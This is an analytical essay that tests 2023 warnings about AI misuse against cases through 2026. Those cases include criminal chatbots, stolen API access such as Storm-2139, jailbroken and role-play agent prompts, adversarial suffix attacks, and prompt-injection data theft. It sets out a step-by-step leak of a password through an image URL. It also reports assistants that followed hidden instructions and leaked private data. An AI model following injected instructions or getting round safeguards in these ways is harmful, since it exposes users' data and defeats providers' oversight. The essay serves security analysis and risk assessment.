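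Flashpoint's *Jailbreaking ChatGPT*, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, took a similar view. The threat-intelligence company had seen criminals jailbreak ChatGPT to produce ransomware and other malicious code, but the code was mostly basic or full of bugs. Flashpoint had seen no attack that used advanced or new code from a chatbot. It expected ChatGPT to help unskilled attackers with simple tasks such as scanning for open ports and writing phishing emails.

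Flashpoint was less careful in explaining why the code was poor. It blamed the models' "fundamental limitation" of relying on existing data, which it said kept them from creating innovative code or new techniques. That gave readers little reason to expect rapid change, but attackers' use of AI did change soon after the second deadline. Sandra Joyce, a vice-president at Google, wrote in November 2025 that attackers had used Gemini mostly for productivity until that January, but had since begun testing new AI-enabled malware in real operations. Attackers also used AI agents in extortion and espionage campaigns that year.

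In *Hacking with AI* (2024), published the day after the OpenAI and Microsoft disclosures, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked whether generative AI can help hackers and broke the question down by phase of attack and type of attacker. This is more useful than asking whether an attack would happen, because both distinctions matter for the cases of 2023 and 2024. The state-linked groups mostly used chatbots to prepare, by researching targets, translating and fixing scripts, and then attacked by other means. Trained professionals like the Hangzhou gang probably worked a little faster, while a beginner like FunkSec's programmer may have gained a working weapon.

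## Criminal chatbots, open models and stolen access

In July 2023 the press reported that criminals had their own version of ChatGPT. A seller on Hack Forums, an English-language hacking site, was offering a chatbot named WormGPT that would help with "all sorts of illegal stuff". The story came from *WormGPT* (2023) by Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker who was working with the email security company SlashNext. He asked WormGPT for an email pressing an employee to pay a fake invoice, and thought the result "remarkably persuasive". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Tool WormGPT Enables Convincing Fake Emails For BEC Attacks* called the chatbot "a powerful weapon". SiliconANGLE's *Cybercriminals are using custom 'WormGPT' for business email compromise attacks* (2023) went further, saying that hackers' use of it was "significantly increasing the success rate" of such attacks.

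Kelley's test had no victim, so it gave no evidence of how often an attack would succeed. His post ended with an offer to demonstrate SlashNext's own product.

### What the customers got

On 8 August 2023, Krebs on Security (2023), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, identified WormGPT's main developer as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais said that about 200 people had paid for WormGPT, and that it was no different from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT. WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a fairly small open-weight model from 2021. Nobody had trained GPT-J to refuse requests, so at first WormGPT's customers had no safeguards to bypass.

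Morais then added restrictions to WormGPT. He told Krebs that he had blocked ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects, and was working on blocking fake-invoice emails, the kind Kelley had tested. Meanwhile, he was still promising forum users malware that antivirus programs wouldn't detect. He stopped selling it the day Krebs's article appeared, and blamed the publicity.

WormGPT cost €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private version for €5,000, according to *Hype vs. Reality*, an assessment by David Sancho and Vincenzo Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro. Its 200 customers would have brought in €20,000 if each bought a single month, or €110,000 if each bought a year.

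FraudGPT, the other famous criminal chatbot of that summer, may never have been a separate model. A Telegram channel called Cashflow Cartel advertised it in late July at $90 a month, together with DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, and claimed more than 3,000 successful users. By August the offers had disappeared. Sancho and Ciancaglini found advertisements and the seller's demo videos, but no proof that any of the four worked. They suspected that the products passed customers' questions to ChatGPT or Google's Bard through stolen accounts, with a jailbreak added. Another product, Evil-GPT, cost $10 and apparently needed a key from OpenAI to work. They concluded that WormGPT was probably the only real custom model on Hack Forums.

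Trend Micro's publicity was less careful than its research. An article on the company in SecurityBrief UK described WormGPT and FraudGPT as helping to "democratise cyber crime". But SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reported that when Trend Micro looked again that year, it still counted only one criminal model. The growth was in services that sold jailbroken access to other companies' chatbots.

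*Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a Sophos study of crime forums, found that many criminals were sceptical too. The researchers came across eight more similar chatbots, but many of the forum posts about language models just offered stolen ChatGPT accounts for sale, according to the version of the study in SC Magazine.

*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (2025), by Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks, describes two chatbots that used the WormGPT name after the original was gone. One was advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both wrote phishing emails and a script for stealing Windows passwords when Simonovich asked. He then jailbroke them to find out which models they ran on. One identified itself as Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, working under instructions to ignore its usual rules. The other had hidden instructions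 not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", and it gave technical details that fit Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Chatbots are sometimes wrong about which model they run on, so the evidence for Mixtral is better than the evidence for Grok.

The Mixtral version had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members, but joining a channel is free, so membership is weak evidence of sales. Simonovich identified no victims. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) nevertheless classed his finding as an incident that had already caused harm.

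### Three routes to a forbidden answer

These products relied on three methods, sometimes in combination. Attackers can jailbreak a provider's model, or they can download an open-weight model and train it further to remove its refusals. They can also use a commercial model through another customer's key or account, which is called stolen model access or LLMjacking.

Someone who steals a paying customer's access gets the same model, with the same refusals, and may still need a jailbreak. But if the provider notices the misuse, any penalty falls on the customer's account.

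| Route | Cost to the attacker | Capability | Risk of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak a provider's model | Often free, but prompts stop working and accounts get banned | Up to that of the best models | High, since the provider can read the requests |
| Run an open-weight model | A computer or rented server, and some skill | Usually below the best commercial models | Low, since no provider sees the requests |
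| Use stolen or resold access | A reseller's fee, or the effort of finding a key | The same as the customer's | Medium, since the logs point to the customer but the bill may give the theft away |

Bans work mainly by making misuse more expensive. Suppose a fraudster wants 1,000 forbidden answers, the provider bans an account after every 50, and each new account costs $20 in fees and trouble. He then needs 20 accounts, for a total of $400. If he uses stolen keys, other people lose their accounts, and he only has to find another key. If he uses an open-weight model, there are no bans, but if its emails fool half as many people, he has to send twice as many to get the same number of victims.

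The best route depends on the job. A weak model is good enough to write a short phishing email, and the payroll thief didn't need a jailbreak. Someone who wants an agent to move through a company's network has more reason to steal access to a strong model. Building a new model for criminals makes little sense in either case. Sancho and Ciancaglini estimated that it would take a dedicated team months, and they thought ChatGPT already met most criminals' needs.

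They expected criminals to sell access to an already jailbroken ChatGPT instead, perhaps with an anonymous account. This prediction held up well. Within about a year, Microsoft discovered a network doing much the same with an image generator.

### Storm-2139

In July 2024, a Microsoft security team noticed that someone was making sexualised images of celebrities with a customer's stolen API key, a string of characters that works like a password for software. The team cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board. Customers had left them exposed on a public platform.

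Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes the tools used by the network behind this, which Microsoft named Storm-2139. A program called de3u let users type a description of a picture into a simple page, so they didn't have to write any code. A relay server then attached a customer's stolen key to the request and passed it to Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models. The service treated the request as coming from that customer.

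They did have to get past several safeguards. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data of DALL-E, its image generator. Microsoft's filters checked both the request and the finished picture, and the service reworded requests to make them safer. De3u was designed to prevent the rewording. It also showed users when a filter had rejected a request, so they could learn by trial and error what got through. When the filter blocked a celebrity's name, some users described the person's appearance instead, and they shared the tricks that worked. Microsoft says it has since dealt with these methods.

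The network produced thousands of images, many of them sexually explicit, misogynistic, violent or hateful. Microsoft kept the celebrities' names out of its court filings but notified the victims it knew of. The network's software could remove the hidden label that marks an image as AI-made, but these labels still helped investigators trace where many of the images came from.

The network was also a business. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides its members into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels; and users. The network's size is uncertain. One anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users, and CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* mentions a tip about a chat server that sold access for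 over $100. But members of the network were blaming each other by then, so these tips aren't very reliable.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, and the court let it seize a website the network depended on. After the case became public in January, members of the network posted the names and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and some informed on each other. On 27 February 2025 the company named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was also preparing to refer people to the police. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of cases that runs to June 2026, reports the seizure but no arrests in this case, although it reports arrests or prison sentences in two others.

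Storm-2139 meets more of the four conditions for jailbreak-enabled harm than the chatbot cases of 2023 and 2024. The celebrities and the customers whose keys the network stole were real victims. The service had safeguards, and Microsoft alleges, based on its own logs and the images it recovered, that users deliberately defeated them. However, three of the seven users listed in the amended complaint don't seem to have made any images that broke Microsoft's rules. They used stolen access but apparently didn't cause the harm that the safeguards were there to prevent.

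It is doubtful whether the condition of uplift was met. By 2024 anyone with a good home computer could run an open image model such as Stable Diffusion, and altered versions would produce sexual images of real people. The celebrities might therefore have suffered much the same abuse without DALL-E. But people went to a lot of trouble to use DALL-E, so they presumably found it better or easier than the alternatives. That suggests some uplift, though nobody has measured how much.

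The case doesn't match BlackBerry's forecast of a cyberattack "credited to ChatGPT", because the network broke into an AI service to make pictures and did so without ChatGPT's help.

*AI Hacking Incidents* dates Storm-2139 to February 2025, seven months after Microsoft found the first stolen key. It also lists two confirmed cases from 2024 in which intruders stole access to models on Amazon's Bedrock service. This kind of misuse was therefore already happening in 2024, when most public discussion was still about clever prompts.

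### Who pays for the model

By 2026 some criminal services that used AI had many victims, and they looked more like ordinary fraud businesses than like WormGPT. RedVDS, for example, rented out cheap virtual computers, which fraudsters combined with generative AI tools for choosing targets and impersonating people. Microsoft, which shut the service down in January 2026, linked it to about $70 million in reported US fraud losses since March 2025. In September the company disrupted EvilTokens, an AI-powered phishing service that had compromised 12,000 inboxes at 10,000 organisations (Waqas, 2026, *Microsoft Disrupts AI-Powered EvilTokens Service Linked to 12,000 Hacked Inboxes*). These figures cover everything the services enabled, and nobody has worked out how much of the damage depended on AI.

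Attackers also went after other people's models directly. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on AI gateways, the servers that connect a company's staff and software to the models it pays for. The intruders stole passwords and keys and used the servers to mine cryptocurrency.

In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent that ran on models its operators didn't own. Symantec's researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reported in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the agent's operators took the decoy for a real model and sent it their complete instructions. They instructed the model to look for vulnerable computers, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It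 could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

The instructions included a jailbreak. One part described reading secret files as ordinary programming work, and another cast the model as a fictional companion who would betray the operator by refusing. Role-play was the standard trick in 2023, when people used it to get lockpicking tips. These operators wanted the model to carry out the break-ins itself, using about 74 tools.

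This combined a jailbreak with stolen access, which meant the model's owner would pay for the computing, the operators would stay anonymous, and a provider that noticed the abuse would ban someone else. But the decoy had no model behind it, so Symantec couldn't see whether the jailbreak would have worked on a real one, and Symantec named no victims. The decoy also received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs searching for usable models, trying out stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files, so this group was one of many seeking free access.

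In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft closed the accounts of five state-linked groups. Closing accounts doesn't stop someone running an open model, and someone who buys resold access can get another key from the reseller.

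## Hidden instructions that hijack AI assistants

An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need an account with the model's provider, because the victim's own assistant reads the attacker's hidden instructions and carries them out. Prompt injection was the main danger Florian Tramèr had in mind when he predicted a security and privacy "disaster" in April 2023. The MIT Technology Review article that quoted him called it "a far bigger problem than jailbreaking".

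### A biography with cows in it

Two researchers had already tried the attack on the chatbot in Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added an instruction to his online biography telling Bing to include the word "cow" somewhere in its output. He wrote it in white text, which people wouldn't see but a chatbot would read. Later, GPT-4 wrote a biography of him that mentioned several awards, "but unfortunately none for his work with cows".

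Kai Greshake, a security researcher and student at Saarland University in Germany, tested on himself how a hidden prompt could be used for fraud. He hid the prompt on a website he had made, then opened the site in Microsoft's Edge browser, which had the Bing chatbot built in. The chatbot wrote as a Microsoft employee offering discounted products and tried to get the user's credit card details. Visiting the page was enough to trigger this. Nobody lost money, since Greshake was the only target.

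The same month, Willison argued in an essay that the worst prompt injection could do depended on what the model was connected to. He had got a translation program to talk like a pirate, which was harmless. But the developer Justin Alvey had just demonstrated a prototype assistant that could search his email and send replies, and a stranger's email might get it to forward his messages and then delete the evidence.

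He suggested that assistants show users each email before sending it, though he knew this wouldn't stop every leak. He had little faith in filters because, he wrote, plenty of them worked 95% of the time, but attackers would look for the 5% of cases where they failed and probably share them on Reddit.

VentureBeat's *How prompt injection can hijack autonomous AI agents like Auto-GPT* made the essay sound more alarming than it was. It reported that Willison had demonstrated an injection "guaranteed to work 100% of the time", but he had used that phrase about defences, saying he hadn't seen one with that guarantee.

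None of these warnings gave a date or the size of the expected losses. They are therefore harder to score than BlackBerry's survey.

### How a picture can leak a password

Suppose an assistant can search its owner's mailbox and show pictures in its replies. A theft could then go like this:

1. The attacker sends the owner an email with a hidden instruction. It tells the assistant to find a password-reset code, add the code to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, and display that address as a picture.
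2. The owner asks for a summary of the day's email. The assistant feeds the attacker's message to the model together with the owner's request.
3. The model follows both sets of instructions. It writes the summary and includes the picture's address, which now ends with the code.
4. The owner's browser tries to load the picture and so sends the whole address to the attacker's server, which records it. There doesn't have to be a picture.

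The owner gets the summary and may notice only a missing image. In a 2023 essay, Willison credits Roman Samoilenko with working out how to leak data from ChatGPT through image URLs.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In the example, these are the mailbox, the attacker's email and the picture. If the assistant can't load outside pictures or contact other computers in any other way, the model may still follow the attacker's instructions, but the code can reach only the owner's screen.

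Willison listed 14 products in which people had found such flaws between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Claude's iPhone app. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They had no reliable way to make the model ignore the hidden instructions.

Stopping a hijacked assistant from sending data to an attacker is also difficult. Willison told the analyst company RedMonk about an attack on Bard, which could load pictures only from Google's own addresses. A researcher noticed that Google lets the public host small programs at some of those addresses, and used one to collect the data. Google fixed this in 2023. In January 2026 the email program Superhuman turned out to have a similar flaw. It allowed pictures from the address where Google hosts its online forms, so a hidden instruction in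 one email could make the assistant copy the contents of dozens of others into an attacker's form.

Willison's archive *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* also describes a cleverer trick from July 2026. Anthropic let Claude open only web addresses that the user had typed, a search had returned, or a page it had already opened had listed. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The sequence of pages Claude opened spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opened.

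EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, was among the most serious of these discoveries. Aim Security, which found the flaw, made it public in June 2025. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. If the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could read the instructions and leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it, and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that Tramèr and Willison were right about the weakness, but it isn't a known case of harm.

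### Willison's forecast, 2023 to 2026

Willison has been unusually open in saying that the harm he expects has still not arrived. In late 2023 he told RedMonk that, to his knowledge, nobody had lost money to prompt injection. He said it "feels inevitable" that somebody would, and he thought people wouldn't take the problem seriously until an attack made headlines.

In September 2025 he told The Economist that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this", as he noted in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (2025). He still thought an expensive attack was only a matter of time. In May 2026, writing about Google's new assistant Gemini Spark, he mentioned the "challenger disaster" in agent security "that we still haven't seen", a reference to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986.

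The threshold for harm differs among these statements. In 2023 he knew of nobody who had lost anything, in 2025 he knew of no theft worth millions, and in 2026 he knew of no disaster. Smaller losses could have happened after 2023 without contradicting the later statements.

In August 2026 Willison recalled predicting a Challenger disaster in 2026 for the security of coding agents, which are programs that write and run software for their users. He added that he "would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of this year". This version of the prediction is more useful than "inevitable" because it has a deadline, but it doesn't define a disaster.

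### Two attacks on real targets

Willison's archive for 2026 consists mostly of demonstrations by researchers, but in two cases somebody attacked real users.

The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used Claude to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on their public project page. The researcher Adnan Khan discovered that a report's title could trick Claude into installing a package containing an attacker's code. The sorting program couldn't publish new versions of Cline, but it shared stored files with a nightly program that could, so an attacker could corrupt those files and steal the publishing key. Khan told Cline about this, but the company was slow to respond.

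An anonymous attacker then published a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The attacker did nothing worse, according to Willison. But the attacker could probably have done a lot of damage, because people who install a coding agent often have passwords and private code on the same machine.

In the other case, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. The attack harmed the account owners, but Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection. He was right, because the hackers didn't hide any instructions. They asked openly, and the bot was able to make the change and didn't properly check who was asking.

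### $6.3 billion from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. If prompt injection caused the theft, it was the disaster Willison had predicted would happen by the end of the year. An AI tool played a part, but the hackers had been at work since June.

That month, an engineer on Binance's wallet team wanted to install a popular AI coding tool. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he clicked a malicious ad and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his passwords, but by then the hackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

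In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They posed as a company that didn't exist, interviewed him several times and sent him a coding test that contained malware. Constantin (2026) describes the last two steps in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. On 20 October the hackers used this engineer's computer, "together with an internal AI tool", to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They took 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, within four minutes, and then took bitcoin and other coins.

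By 3 November, Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the money. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Neither Landymore nor Constantin describes a hidden instruction, and the hackers had no obvious need for one. Anyone who controls an employee's computer can open the company's AI tool and type requests, which the tool will probably treat as the employee's own. If the hackers did this, the theft was more like stolen model access than an email with hidden instructions for an assistant. It is also unclear whether the hackers had to bypass any safeguards in the tool.

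The security executive Ori Segal said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The hackers also used a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a reason to stress the fake interviews, but the sequence of events supports his assessment.

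The AI tool may still have mattered a lot. It helped the hackers get from one engineer's machine to those of two wallet developers, and without that step they might have failed. But they had already broken into two computers without it, and might well have reached the others the same way. The headline about "vibe coding" (getting an AI to write software) exaggerates AI's role. The engineer was trying to install a coding tool, but the fake Homebrew would have been just as dangerous to someone installing other software.

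On the evidence published so far, the Binance theft doesn't fulfil Willison's forecast, though someone who remembered only that he was waiting for millions of dollars to disappear could easily think it did.

### What a quiet period is evidence of

The wait may have been long because the danger was never as great as it seemed, or because defences have caught up. Two tests offer some support for the second explanation. In the first half of 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. In July, Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to test its coding agent Claude Code, tried 720 injections based on 72 scenarios. None worked against Anthropic's newest models when they ran in "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action before it happens.

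Results like these suggest that the tested attacks rarely succeed, but they don't rule out occasional successes. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of 720 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁷²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.4%, or one success in 240 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who sent the same kinds of injection to 100,000 assistants could expect about 400 successes. The true rate may be far lower, but it could be higher for a method the testers hadn't thought of.

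The security researcher Johann Rehberger, by contrast, thinks that AI companies mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for "the presence of robust security". He argues that they let unreliable models take more and more consequential actions because it "worked last time". Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed this argument, which borrows an idea from Diane Vaughan's work on organisations. When a company ignores a safety rule and nothing happens, it ignores the rule again, until doing so becomes normal. People have partly blamed the Challenger disaster on this habit.

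On this view, each quiet year makes the eventual accident worse, because companies connect more data to their assistants and check them less. Anthropic reduced human checking in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans, so that users no longer had to approve every risky step themselves. That wasn't necessarily careless, because Anthropic had evidence that people are bad at catching dangerous commands. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, it inserted one clearly dangerous command into each session, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

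Later that month, Rehberger showed that auto mode could fail too. He got Claude Code to download an archive and run code that activated a malicious file inside it, and he reported an 80% success rate. In a few runs Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the attempt. After a reader's objection, Willison agreed that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude hadn't followed any hidden instructions. Both recommend running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a hijacked agent can't reach anything valuable.

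Suppose someone starts out undecided between the two readings, and assigns numbers to each. If the risk is low, the chance of a major loss is, say, 5% every year. If the risk is building up, the chance is 10% in the first year, 20% in the second, 40% in the third and 80% in the fourth.

| | Risk is low | Risk is building up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of three quiet years | 0.95³ = 0.86 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43 |
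| Belief after three quiet years | 66% | 34% |
| Chance of a major loss in year four | 5% | 80% |

Three quiet years should raise this person's confidence that the risk is low from 50% to 66%. But the overall chance of a major loss in the coming year has risen from 7.5% to 30%, because the danger is now so much greater if the less likely reading is correct. The numbers are invented, and a slower build-up would give a smaller increase. Still, the example shows that a quiet period can be evidence of safety without being a good reason to relax.

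Two other explanations are more mundane. Criminals may not bother with prompt injection while older tricks work so well. The Binance hackers, for example, needed little more than a fake job to get started. Thefts may also be going unnoticed, since someone whose assistant leaked a password through a missing picture would probably blame an ordinary hack.

More quiet years won't do much to show which explanation is right, but email companies and AI providers could help by counting the injections that criminals plant and how many of them work. Thousands of failed attempts would suggest that the defences are good, while only a handful of attempts would suggest that criminals haven't really tried. A growing number of near misses like Cline would support Rehberger, especially if companies kept giving their agents more access anyway. Companies could also test their own assistants by planting harmless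 instructions in incoming email, like Narayanan's cow, and counting how often the assistants follow them.

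## Nearly unlimited harmful information: propaganda, sexual images and bomb instructions

BlackBerry and Willison worried about break-ins and stolen data, but much of the public worry in 2023 was about what chatbots would write. On 27 July, Cade Metz (2023) of The New York Times reported that researchers had shown how anyone could get past the leading chatbots' safety measures and generate "nearly unlimited amounts of harmful information". He wrote that their work added to a concern that chatbots could "flood the internet with false and dangerous information".

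The article gave no date and no estimate of the damage, but there is now plenty of evidence about the content people feared most.

### A program that finds jailbreaks

People had written the jailbreaks of early 2023 by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that found them automatically. It looked for a string of text that, added to the end of a forbidden request, would make a model start its reply by agreeing. A model builds on what it has already written, so a reply that starts by agreeing usually goes on to give the answer. The program began with a meaningless string, tried many small changes, kept the most promising one, and repeated this hundreds of times. It needed access to a model's inner workings, so the researchers ran it on open-weight models. They searched for strings that worked on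 many requests and several models at once, and these strings also worked on commercial models.

The researchers then tried 388 harmful requests on five commercial models. They counted a success if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Model | Request alone | With an added string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
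| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The last column counts a success if any of several strings worked. The best single short string succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 35% against GPT-4. Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may be why the strings worked so much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2. One of the researchers spent at most 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed against GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

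Zou and colleagues thought that releasing their attacks would do little extra harm "for the time being", because handwritten jailbreaks were already easy to find. They expected the risk to grow as people built systems that act on their own.

Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that "you can create as many of these attacks as you want", which supports the word "unlimited" only for the number of jailbreaks. Someone with one working jailbreak can already get a great deal of forbidden text, and more jailbreaks help only if the provider blocks the first. The harm depends on whether anyone reads the text or acts on it, which the researchers didn't study.

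The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, went further than most and doubted that anyone would ever fully secure language models against this kind of attack. (His title also uses "prompt injection" to refer to a jailbreak.) Nothing since has proved him wrong, but that doesn't mean the predicted wave of harm arrived.

### Propaganda in search of an audience

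Since 2024, OpenAI has been describing propaganda campaigns that used its models. It grades their reach from one to six on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. Category One content stays in one community on one platform, Category Two content appears on several platforms but doesn't spread to real communities, and Category Four includes campaigns that reach the mainstream media.

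OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and rated none of them above Category Two. The models had often refused requests, and some operators carelessly published the refusal messages on their own websites and social media accounts. In October 2024 OpenAI gave the same rating to four networks that had posted about elections that year. Most of their posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. A hoax about the use of AI reached the largest social media audience of any deception OpenAI described that month.

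About 50 countries held elections in 2024, which made it a good year to test the fear of AI propaganda. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, collected by WIRED. Half weren't meant to deceive anyone. For example, a candidate with laryngitis used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the deceptive items would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI.

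The best-known fake was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, and the political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine. A voice impersonator could have made it for a little more money, so AI hardly changed the cost.

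Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that there would be no AI "misinformation apocalypse", so they were judging their own forecast. Their sample also includes only what journalists noticed, and journalists are more likely to notice fake voices and pictures than written text. But other researchers came to similar conclusions. According to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*, the Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during European elections, and these mostly reached people who already agreed with their message. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies elections at Syracuse University, told Tech Brew for *What happened to the AI election* (2024) that the concerns about deepfakes "didn't really come to pass". Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute still thought that AI was undermining trust in democracy. He may be right, because counting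 viral posts doesn't measure trust.

Models have improved enormously since 2024, but the audiences are still mostly small. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Most of the content got little or no response from real people. Four of the nine show how loosely the amount of content was related to its reach:

| Operation | What Claude helped to produce | Known audience | Category |
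|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers | One |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Several video channels, with no sign of wider spread | Three |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | FM radio listeners, Telegram and local news sites | Four |

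The radio station reached people because it already had a transmitter. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an even clearer example, in which a user connected to a Russian network had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but the same model wrote them all from the same prompt, so the quality of the AI can't explain much of the difference in views.

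Kapoor and Narayanan had argued before the elections that AI makes propaganda cheaper to write but not to distribute. Suppose a campaign spends $1,000 on writers and $9,000 on advertising and fake accounts. If AI makes the writing free, the campaign can spend the full $10,000 on distribution and increase its reach by about 11%. A campaign that had spent half its money on writers, perhaps because it published in 20 languages, would double its reach. So AI can help some propagandists a lot, but their reach is still limited by how much distribution they can afford.

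The more recent cases fit this pattern. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) put two campaigns about data centres and tariffs in Category One. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank whose posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. AI companies have a motive to play down the effect of their products, tend to catch campaigns before they gain an audience, and can't report the ones they don't notice. Still, outsiders would find it hard to miss a campaign that changed an election or reached tens of millions of people.

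### How much did refusals matter to propagandists?

Some of these operators did work around refusals. In the Central African Republic, an operator asked Claude to name real people as militants, which might have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. A Turkish company building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia toned down its wording after refusals and carried on. But many of the requests were ones a politician's press office might make, such as for 50 tweets praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The tweets were deceptive because they were presented as the work of ordinary Kenyans.

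A refusal also didn't necessarily stop a campaign. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The wider operation used Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI found little trace of the campaign online. The most popular meme on one site had 108 views, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten each.

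An operation with a small audience can still do considerable harm. One that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it to imitate him. The operators then held political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that the account was AI-assisted. They also compiled psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two, the same as the little-read news sites, because the Breakout Scale measures how far content spreads, not the danger to Iranian dissidents when someone else has records of their private conversations.

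### A contest to make fake pictures of Taylor Swift

Sexual images did reach a large audience. In late January 2024, fake pornographic pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. The Verge reported that one stayed up for about 17 hours and got more than 45 million views, 300 times as many as the most successful tweet in OpenAI's Russian batch.

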